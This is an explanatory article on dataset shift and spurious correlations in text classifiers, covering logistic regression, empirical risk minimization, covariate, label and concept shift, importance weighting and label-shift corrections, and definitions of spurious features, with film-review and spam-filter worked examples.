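# Dataset shift and spurious correlations: how a classifier that relies on shortcut features fails when the data change

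## What does a classifier learn, and why does it matter where its data come from?

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the data used to train a machine-learning system and the distribution of the data it handles afterwards. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the right answer and a feature that has no bearing on what the answer means. For example, a successful film director's name appears mostly in favourable reviews, though the name itself expresses no opinion. A system that relies on such a link can work well as long as new data resemble the training data. When they no longer do, it makes mistakes that nobody would expect from its test scores.

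Sorting film reviews into positive and negative is a simple enough task to show how this happens.

### From a review to a probability

A classifier is a function that takes an input, x, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, y. Here x is the text of a review, and y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. A programmer could write the function by hand, with rules such as "positive if 'love' appears without 'don't' in front of it". *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) points out that such rules are fragile as situations and data change. The usual method is supervised learning. People collect a training set of reviews, each paired with its correct class, or label, and an algorithm fits the function to those pairs. Classifiers learned this way can also be fragile when the data change.

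The algorithm works on features, which are measurable properties of the input. A bag-of-words classifier has one feature for each word in its vocabulary, and the feature's value is the number of times that word occurs in the review. Word order doesn't affect these counts, so "not good, just long" and "good, just not long" have identical features.

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, a number that is positive if the feature counts towards a positive verdict and negative if it counts against. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

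z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z can be any number, so the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The classifier treats the result as the probability that the review is positive, and labels the review positive if the result exceeds 0.5.

Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example, with six features and made-up weights, of classifying a review that calls a film hokey and second-rate but enjoyable. The review has three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5) and two from a list of negative words (weight −5.0), which contribute 7.5 − 10 = −2.5. From these words alone, the probability of a positive review would be about 0.08. The other features are the presence of "no", the number of pronouns such as "I" and "you", the presence of an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. Together with the constant, they add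 3.33, which brings the total to 0.83 and the probability to 0.70. The positive classification is correct, but it depends on the review's length and pronouns, which don't express an opinion about the film.

### How training sets the weights

Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. Logistic regression uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the review above, the loss is −ln(0.70) = 0.36 if the review is positive and −ln(0.30) = 1.2 if it is negative. A wrong answer given with high confidence has a much higher loss than one given with low confidence.

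The gradient descent algorithm then changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. For a single review, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight of word j is (ŷ − y)xⱼ, where ŷ is the classifier's probability, y the true label and xⱼ the word's count. Suppose all weights start at zero, so that ŷ is 0.5, and the first review is positive (y = 1). With a step size of 0.1, the weight of every word that occurs once in that review increases by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. "Masterpiece" and the director's name get the same increase, because the formula uses a word's count but not its meaning. Over thousands of reviews, the increases and decreases for a word like "the" roughly cancel, while a word that appears more often in positive reviews builds up a positive weight.

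In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression to sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with large weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had strongly positive weights, as they should, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". "Seagal", the surname of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

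Larger models learn shortcuts too. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined RoBERTa, a neural language model, after further training on film reviews, and found "Spielberg" grouped with genuinely positive words. Logistic regression still shows the mechanism clearly, because each weight can be inspected and a neural network is essentially many such units stacked together. The August 2026 release of the standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), still uses logistic regression to teach text classification.

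### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

To state what "resembling the training data" means, one needs three notions from probability. Take 1,000 imaginary reviews and count those that contain the word "dull":

| | Negative | Positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "dull" | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not contain "dull" | 410 | 490 | 900 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of each combination of input and label. A review drawn at random from this collection contains "dull" and is negative with probability 0.09. The marginal distributions, P(x) and P(y), each describe one variable alone. A review contains "dull" with probability 0.10 and is negative with probability 0.50. A conditional distribution gives the probability of one variable once the other is known. The probability that a review containing "dull" is negative, P(negative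 | dull), is 0.9, but the probability that a negative review contains "dull", P(dull | negative), is only 0.18.

The joint distribution splits into a marginal and a conditional in either direction:

P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y)

In the example, 0.9 × 0.10 and 0.18 × 0.50 both equal 0.09. The split matters because a change in the world may change one factor but not the other, and the remedy depends on which one changed.

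Logistic regression estimates only P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. It does not model what inputs with each label are like in general. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Logistic Regression*, illustrate this with pictures of dogs and cats. If all the dogs in the training pictures wear collars and none of the cats do, the classifier can separate the two classes by the collar alone and need not learn anything else about dogs.

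### The assumption behind standard training

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave a compact statement of it in the early 1990s. Inputs x come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution P(x). A "supervisor" attaches a label to each according to P(y|x), also fixed and unknown. The learner has a family of functions f(x, w) to choose from, one for each setting of the weights w, and wants the one with the lowest risk, which is the expected loss over the joint distribution:

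R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows P(x, y). ERM puts the average loss over the m training examples in its place:

E(w) = (1/m) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

and picks the weights that make the average smallest. Fitting a logistic regression by cross-entropy is one case of it.

The substitution is reasonable if the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution that will produce the future cases. Statisticians call such examples "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Under that assumption, the average loss of any one fixed function approaches its true risk as examples accumulate. But training selects the function that happens to do best on those particular examples, so its training loss is likely to be lower than its true risk. Vapnik's theory bounds this gap. The bound shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to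 the flexibility of the family of functions, which is n + 1 for a linear rule on n features. For a bag-of-words classifier with 20,000 words and 10,000 training reviews, such a bound guarantees almost nothing about the true risk.

The bounds also hold for any P(x, y), as long as it doesn't change. That generality is a strength of the theory, but it means the guarantee applies equally whether directors' names predict verdicts or only opinions do.

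### What a held-out test measures

In practice, people check a classifier by splitting the labelled data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other, called the held-out or test set. Because the test examples played no part in choosing the weights, the accuracy on them is a fair estimate of accuracy on new examples drawn from the same distribution.

The estimate can be quite precise, and calculating it requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. Vapnik reports that a neural network trained on 9,709 handwritten and printed digits from US mail misread 5.1% of 2,007 other digits. If those 2,007 were independent draws, the standard error is about half a percentage point, and the true error rate on digits from the same source is very probably between 4% and 6%.

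In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Benchmarks, which are shared test sets built on this split, have become the dominant way of evaluating models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

Testing a classifier on held-out reviews catches overfitting. A classifier that has memorized its training reviews, down to typing errors that happened to occur in positive ones, will do badly on the test reviews. Patterns peculiar to the training sample do not recur in the test sample, so the score falls and the builders notice.

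A director's reputation is a different sort of accident because it affects reviews throughout the collection, so a random split puts the correlation in both the training and test sets. If 90% of the training reviews that mention a certain director are positive, then about 90% of the test reviews that mention the same director will be positive too. Wang and Culotta note that because the training and test sets in their own data share the correlation, one should not expect removing the spurious words to improve accuracy on a random test sample. Accuracy may well drop, since the name helped the classifier predict the label.

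The expected test accuracy of a classifier f is the probability, under P(x, y), that f(x) equals y. Two classifiers that are right equally often under P therefore have the same expected accuracy, even if one relies on the words "dull" and "enjoyable" and the other on names. A larger test set does not help distinguish them, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same probability.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, as it would have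 with any of these rules. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because the network had learned to go by position.

Moving the shapes produced out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different distribution than the training set. Only such data could distinguish between the rules the classifier might have learned. The experimenters knew which feature to move because they had added it themselves. Researchers working with real reviews aren't given a list of the features a classifier might rely on.

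Relying on position or names is not always a mistake. If future data come from the same distribution as the training data, a classifier that uses the director's name is more accurate than one that ignores it, so using it, as ERM does, is the right choice. This reliance becomes a problem when future data come from a different distribution.

### Where the study of the problem came from

Statisticians and economists studied biased samples well before machine learning had a name for the problem. A street survey under-represents people who have trouble walking, so conclusions from it may not hold for the whole population. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, gave a correction that lets analysts still use ordinary regression on such samples. He applied it to women's labour supply, where wages are recorded only for women who have jobs.

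Machine learning researchers described the same worry under many names. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) list "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points" among them, and complain that the inconsistent terms made the literature hard to search. They trace the term "dataset shift" to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues that grew out of a 2006 workshop. The editors' motivating example is a spam filter that takes a few years to develop while spam keeps changing. They define dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test, P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y), and observe that textbook methods assume the two distributions are identical.

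That definition covers only the data, but the same shift can make one classifier fail and leave another unaffected. For example, moving the stars and moons around does not harm a classifier that relies on shape. To explain or predict a failure, we need to know both what changed in the world and what the classifier was relying on.

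## In what ways can the data change, and which changes can be corrected?

A spam filter can become less accurate because people start writing about new subjects, because spam makes up a smaller share of the mail, or because users no longer want newsletters they used to welcome. Each change alters a different part of the joint distribution P(x, y). Under certain assumptions, the old training data are enough to correct for some changes, but they are of no use for others.

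### The kinds of shift

Moreno-Torres and colleagues begin with cause and effect. In some problems the input determines the label. Their example is credit-card fraud, where the way someone uses a card settles whether there is fraud. In others the label produces the input, as in medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. They write the joint distribution as P(y|x)P(x) when the input determines the label and as P(x|y)P(y) when the label produces the input, and define the kinds of shift by which factor changes:

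- Covariate shift occurs only where the input determines the label. P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x).
- Label shift, which they call prior probability shift, occurs only where the label produces the input. P_train(y) ≠ P_test(y), while P_train(x|y) = P_test(x|y).
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between the two. Either P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, or, where the label produces the input, P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same.

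The causal direction matters because a change in the data can alter one conditional distribution but not the other. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough, and 10% of people without it. When 1% of the population has flu, the probability that someone with a cough has flu is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099) = 0.07. When 20% has it, the probability is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67. Flu causes coughing as often as before, so P(x|y) is the same, but P(y|x) has risen about ninefold. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use a similar example to warn against assuming covariate shift during an epidemic. Under that assumption P(y|x) stays fixed, so a doctor would keep treating a cough as weak evidence of flu.

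Film reviews can fit either description, depending on who labelled them. If the label is the reviewer's own verdict, it produces the words, but if paid annotators labelled the reviews by reading them, the words determine the label.

Authors use these names differently, so readers need to check each paper's definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), the opposite of the usual meaning, and another with two conflicting definitions. Their own closing summary defines prior probability shift by a constant P(y|x), although their formal definition uses a constant P(x|y). Newer papers add "target shift" for label shift, and "outcome shift" or "Y|X-shift" for a change in P(y|x). Many also drop the causal condition and use "covariate shift" whenever P(y|x) stays the same.

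### Covariate shift and importance weights

Suppose a film-review classifier gets 5% of long reviews wrong and 20% of short ones. Long reviews make up 80% of the training data, so the average error there is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If a website then uses the classifier on a set of reviews in which 80% are short, the average error rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%, even though the meaning of any given review hasn't changed.

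The correction comes from writing out the expected loss on the new data:

R_test = ∫ L(y, f(x)) P_test(y|x) P_test(x) dx dy

Under covariate shift, P_train(y|x) can replace P_test(y|x). Multiplying and dividing by P_train(x) then gives

R_test = ∫ [P_test(x)/P_train(x)] L(y, f(x)) P_train(x, y) dx dy

This is an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight P_test(x)/P_train(x). In the example, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a long review and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a short one. The weighted error on the training data is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 20% = 17%, the same as the error on the website. We can therefore estimate the new error, or train a classifier to reduce it, without labelling any new reviews.

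Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that this ratio is the best weight for large samples when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(y|x). For example, a straight line can't match a curve everywhere, but the weights move it closer to the curve where the new data lie. If the model can reproduce the true P(y|x), ordinary training works just as well with enough data.

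Nobody knows the two densities in practice, but a second classifier can estimate their ratio. It learns to tell old reviews from new ones, using a mixture with equal numbers of each. Four in five of the short reviews in this mixture come from the website, so a good classifier gives a short review a probability of 0.8 of being new. The weight is then 0.8/0.2 = 4, as before. Estimating the weights this way requires new reviews but not their labels.

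### Why weighting needs overlapping data

If the training data contained no short reviews, P_train(x) would be zero for them and no weight could make up for their absence. Lenders have this problem when a fixed rule rejects every applicant below some score, because they never learn whether those applicants would have repaid.

Weighting can also fail when the overlap is merely small. The effective sample size, (Σr)²/Σr², where r is the weight of each example, roughly measures how much information remains. With 800 long reviews at weight 0.25 and 200 short ones at weight 4, the 1,000 reviews carry about as much information as 308 unweighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 were short, each would need a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would fall to about 16. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, but it would depend mostly on the ten short reviews.

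High-dimensional data make this worse, as *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) points out. Two collections of text may differ only slightly in how often each word occurs, but across thousands of words these differences make the collections easy to tell apart, and the weights become extreme. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they compare treated and untreated patients without a randomized trial. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that in several settings, as the number of recorded characteristics grows, the two groups can overlap fully only if the average difference between their means shrinks to zero.

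Many of the features that shift may be irrelevant to the label. In the model that *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses, each irrelevant feature that shifts by an amount τ multiplies the main term of the weighted classifier's excess error by 1 + τ²/3. When τ = 0.5, one such feature increases that term by about 8%, but twenty multiply it by about 5. The proposed remedy is to learn which features matter for the prediction and weight by those alone. A simpler option is to soften the weights, for example by raising each to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but reduces variance. In the book that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited, Kanamori and Shimodaira give a criterion for choosing how much to soften them.

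### Why weighting does little for large networks

A large neural network can usually fit every training example, so it has no errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weighting training examples affects such networks. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, counting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the networks' predictions. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

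The result also held for BERT, a pretrained language model, when it was trained to recognize paraphrases. The effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to fade, whereas people usually train BERT for three or four. Weighting may therefore work in ordinary use only because training stops early.

Theory about linear classifiers suggests why the effect fades. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, and gradient descent can always reduce it by making the classifier more confident. As confidence grows, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the loss. In the long run the boundary settles where its distance from the nearest examples is greatest. Giving one example a weight of 3 is the same as putting three copies of it in the training set. The copies lie at the same point, so they don't change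 where that boundary is. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formalizes this reasoning and extends it to nonlinear networks under further assumptions.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that importance weighting fails because of the loss function, not the size of the network. For an example that the classifier gets right by a margin z, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying that loss by 100 has the same effect as reducing z by 4.6, which becomes negligible as z grows. If the loss falls off like 1/z instead, multiplying it by 100 is equivalent to dividing z by 100, which matters however large z is. Weighted training with such losses gave up to 9% better test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. When one class has 10 times as many examples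 as the other, their theory implies that the rare class should count about 1,000 times as much, the cube of the usual weight of 10.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why re-weighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without re-weighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but couldn't tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, re-weighting makes the network learn about rare classes sooner but doesn't change the solution that training eventually reaches.

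So weights remain useful for simple models, and for networks if training stops early. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) also restored some of the weights' effect, though choosing the size of the penalty is hard. Discarding examples of the over-represented class did change the networks' predictions, but it left less data for training.

### Label shift and the corrected probability

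Label shift has a correction that leaves the trained classifier as it is. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem, which gives

P(x|y) = P(y|x)P(x)/P(y)

in both the old data and the new. Label shift means that P(x|y) is the same in both, so one can set the two right-hand sides equal and solve for the new P(y|x):

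P_test(y|x) = P_train(y|x) × [P_test(y)/P_train(y)] × [P_train(x)/P_test(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so we don't need to know it. We only need to multiply each class's old probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then divide each result by their total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a spam filter was trained on mail that was 50% spam but is used on mail that is 10% spam, and it gives a message a 0.80 probability of being spam. The correction multiplies 0.80 by 0.1/0.5, which gives 0.16, and multiplies the 0.20 probability of legitimate mail by 0.9/0.5, which gives 0.36. The corrected probability of spam is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31, so the message should go to the inbox. After the correction, only messages that originally scored above 0.90 are more likely to be spam than not. In logistic regression, the correction is equivalent to subtracting 2.2,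 the natural logarithm of 9, from the constant b.

The formula assumes that the filter's scores are accurate probabilities. If an overconfident network gives nearly every message a score of 0.9999 or 0.0001, the correction will change hardly any of its decisions.

### Estimating the new class shares

The correction requires the new share of spam, which nobody knows until someone labels some mail. Two methods estimate it from unlabelled messages.

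Saerens and colleagues estimate the new share with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts by assuming that the class shares haven't changed and averages the filter's scores over the new messages to get a first estimate. It then corrects every score using that estimate, averages again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

For example, suppose a filter gives only two scores, 0.80 and 0.20. In the training data, 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail got the higher score. If 10% of new mail is spam, 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of all new mail will get the higher score. The average score is 0.26 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.20 = 0.36, so the first estimate is 36% spam. The next estimates are 27% and 22%, and later ones eventually settle at the true 10%.

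The other method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each class to examples of each true class. Under label shift, these rates stay the same in the new data because they depend only on what messages of each class look like. If q is the new share of spam, the filter should flag a fraction 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) of the mail. It flags 0.26, so q = 0.06/0.6 = 0.10. With more classes, the calculation becomes a system of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true class shares as data accumulate, even if the classifier is biased or its scores are poor probabilities. Epidemiologists had used a version of this method since the 1960s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

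The confusion-matrix method requires the classifier to respond differently to different classes. If a filter flagged 55% of spam and 45% of legitimate mail, the divisor would be 0.1 instead of 0.6, and an error of one percentage point in the flagging rate would become an error of ten points in the estimated share. If it flagged both equally often, the equation would have no unique solution. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which applies the method to class shares that keep changing, mentions this amplification of small errors as its main limitation. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that the EM method depends instead on the accuracy of the classifier's outputs, because it uses them in place of the true probabilities.

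Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on two classes of equal size and tested it at nine class shares. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. Correcting the network's outputs raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with the EM estimate, 93.1% with the confusion-matrix estimate and 94.0% with the true share. When the shares were between 40% and 60%, the correction made almost no difference.

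Lipton and colleagues used their estimates as importance weights to retrain the classifier. In their experiments on photographs, they trained the networks for only 10 passes through the data, and Byrd and Lipton later found that the benefit of such weights can disappear with longer training. Adjusting the outputs is therefore safer for a fully trained network, if its predicted probabilities are accurate.

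### Concept shift and the need for new labels

Suppose reviewers who used to write "sick" about films that disgusted them start using it as praise. Unlabelled reviews can show that the word has become more common, but not which meaning it has, because the same texts are compatible with either. Old labels record only the old meaning. Correcting for concept shift therefore requires new labels or equivalent outside knowledge.

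When labels arrive after each prediction, for instance when users mark messages as spam, a drift detector can check whether the relation has changed. A common design tracks the error rate on newly labelled examples and records the lowest rate so far. If that rate was 10% over 1,000 examples, its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The detector might issue a warning when the error rate rises two standard errors above the lowest rate, to about 11.9%, and signal drift at three, about 12.8%. The builders then retrain the classifier on the examples that have arrived since the warning. Another design compares the error rates on recent and older examples, and drops the older examples when the rates differ by more than chance would explain.

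Many systems have no detector and retrain on a schedule, using a moving window of recent data. A short window adapts quickly but contains few examples, which makes the new classifier noisy. A long one contains more, but if the change came 1,000 examples ago and the window holds 5,000, four-fifths of the training data still reflect the old relation. Detectors have limits too. They give late warnings when labels are slow to arrive, as with a loan that takes years to default, and a rising error rate doesn't identify the kind of shift. The change from long to short reviews, which raised the error from 8% to 17%, would set off the same alarm. (Noticing a fall in accuracy without any labels is harder still.)

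New labels are expensive, so it helps to know which cases to label. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on census data from California to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then applied it to data from Puerto Rico. To find where the relation between income and the other variables had changed, they fitted one model to each place and looked for the kinds of people, present in both, for whom the models disagreed most. These were mainly college graduates in business and education jobs, so it is sensible to label that group first. The study also found that a small labelled sample from the new place generally helped a great deal.

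### When both factors change

A new place or period can change both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues did not name this case. They thought it was rarer than the other cases and considered it "impossible to solve".

Lipton and colleagues say that someone with only old labels and new inputs cannot correct a shift without making assumptions about it. If an unrecorded variable affects both the input and the label, neither the covariate-shift assumption nor the label-shift assumption holds exactly, but they say label shift can still be a good approximation. To check it, they propose estimating the new class shares, weighting the old examples to match, and comparing the weighted inputs with the new ones. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the label-shift assumption is wrong. With a spam filter, this would happen if the new mail contained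 a kind of message that no mixture of the old spam and old legitimate mail could account for.

With some new labels, one can work out how much each change contributes to a loss of accuracy. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a standard formula for this. Let Z₀(x) be the expected loss on input x under the old relation and Z₁(x) the expected loss under the new one. Then

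E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

where E₀ averages over the old data and E₁ over the new. The term in parentheses is the effect of the new mix of inputs, and the remaining term is the effect of the new relation. Return to the website with mostly short reviews, and suppose the error on short reviews has also risen from 20% to 30%, because their writers have taken up new slang. The total error is now 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%, up from 8%. Of the 17 points lost, 9 come from the larger share of short reviews and 8 from the slang. Weighting might recover some of the 9, but only new labels can help with the 8. The paper's own method goes further and searches for subgroups with large losses, since an average can hide them.

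This division only makes sense for inputs that occur in both datasets. If the old data contain no short reviews, they don't define an old P(y|x) for short reviews to compare with the new one. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the two relations mainly on inputs that are common in both datasets. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead proposes a new definition of concept shift that doesn't require the two datasets to overlap. It also gives ways to estimate this shift from finite samples and a bound on the resulting error.

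### What causes the data to change

The corrections above depend on assumptions about which factor has changed. Unlabelled data can seldom show which factor it was, so the best guide is often how the change came about. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate the causes of shift from the kinds of shift, because one cause can produce several kinds.

With selection bias, some examples are less likely than others to enter the training set. If a server loses records at random, the distribution does not shift. Selection that depends only on the input, as when a faulty sensor under-reports one area, can cause covariate shift, while selection that depends only on the label can cause label shift. Medical researchers often create label shift deliberately in case-control studies, by recruiting equal numbers of people with and without a disease that is rare in the population. The correction for label shift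 suits such data well because the researchers know they selected people by label.

Selection that depends on both the input and the label can produce any kind of shift and is difficult to correct. In Heckman's example of women's wages, the wage a woman could earn affects whether she takes a job, and so whether the data include that wage. Heckman's correction models selection into the sample together with the outcome. It tends to work poorly unless some variable affects selection but not the outcome.

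Any of the factors can also change over time or between places. A classifier trained on satellite images from summer may be used on winter images, which show different vegetation, and the share of people who respond to an advertisement varies between cities. Adversaries are harder to plan for because they choose how the data change. Spammers rewrite their messages in response to the filter, so they may learn to get around a correction that worked on last year's shift.

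### Which kinds of shift are common in practice

Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on covariate shift, but studies of tabular data, such as census records, suggest that P(y|x) changes more often. Liu and colleagues examined classifiers on five datasets about income, health coverage, residential moves, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They looked at 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and divided each loss into a part due to the inputs and a part due to P(y|x). In 87% of the pairs, the change in P(y|x) accounted for more than half the loss. The examples they present in detail vary considerably:

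| Task and change | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Part of the loss due to the changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

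Covariate shift was prominent only in the comparison over time. To study it further, the researchers had to create it by training on mostly younger Californians and testing on mostly older ones. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the drop was due to a change in P(y|x), so covariate shift can still lower accuracy considerably where it occurs.

They suspect that missing variables explain why P(y|x) changes so often. Suppose that 80% of graduates who work in finance earn more than $50,000, and 40% of other graduates do. In a place where half of graduates work in finance, 60% of all graduates earn that much. In a place where a quarter work in finance, 50% do. If the data include education but not industry, P(y|x) differs between the two places, which is a concept shift. If the data also include industry, P(y|x) is the same in both places, and the same difference in employment is a covariate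 shift. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what people chose to record, and adding a column to the data can turn a problem that needs new labels into one that weighting can address.

Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion, though much of it comes from overlapping research. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) is an expanded version of the same study, with eight datasets and 172 pairs. It again found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common, and that training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts from one place to another, but they all come from three census tasks of the kind that Liu and colleagues used.

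*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight prediction tasks that use business records. It classifies the shift as mainly covariate in four tasks and as both covariate and concept in the other four. This is weak evidence about concept shift because the classification relies on changes in accuracy. Accuracy rose in all four tasks with supposed concept shift, which could mean only that the new data had more examples of the classes that are easier to predict.

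These results do not carry over directly to images and text. A photograph or a review usually contains what a person needs to label it, so Liu and colleagues expect P(y|x) to be more stable there unless the labels are unreliable. But that expectation applies to the whole input. Even if the full text of a film review still determines its label, a single word in it, such as a director's name, can stop predicting whether the review is positive.

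## When is a correlation spurious?

Most people would say that "wonderful" should count towards a positive film review and "Spielberg" should not, but the rule behind that judgement is harder to state. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, meaning it arose by chance or because a third factor affects both variables. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 4% of them. More common criteria were whether a correlation generalizes to new data (44% of papers), is relevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one a human would use (18%). Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field still has no unified definition of a shortcut.

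The words "wonderful", "Spielberg", "not", and "pizza" show how the main definitions differ. "Pizza" predicts a positive restaurant review if the reviewers happen to like pizza.

### Would a reader let the word decide?

Wang and Culotta use human judgement to decide which correlations are spurious. They call a word's correlation with the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label. By this test, "wonderful" is genuine, and "Spielberg" and "pizza" are spurious. Two annotators who sorted words this way agreed on 96% of them and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. "Not" is hard to classify because it can't decide the label alone, but a reader who skips it will misread "not good".

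Which features are relevant also depends on the task. Bell and Wang describe a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, of a person holding up a fish called a tench. ImageNet has a label for "tench" but none for "angler", so the fish is the core feature and the person is background. With a different list of labels, the person could be the core feature and the fish could be background.

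### Would changing the word change the label?

The causal definition relies on an imagined experiment: change one feature, keep everything else the same, and see whether the label changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement for classifiers. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the director's name, and let X(z) be the review as it would have read if Z had been z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

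f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Whether a classifier should meet this requirement depends on how the same change affects the correct label. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives the example "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", which is still positive if "Spielberg" is replaced with "Zhang". Changing "pizza" to "sushi" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion either. But changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" reverses it, and so does deleting "not" from "not good". By this test, "Spielberg" and "pizza" are spurious features, while "wonderful" and "not" are genuine ones.

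The test, which asks whether changing a word would change the label, assumes that a reader assigns the label. If the label is the writer's own verdict, editing the text afterwards can't change it, so even "wonderful" would seem spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, suggests reversing the question in this case and asking whether a different label would have changed the word. A writer who hated the film would not have called it wonderful, but would still have named its director.

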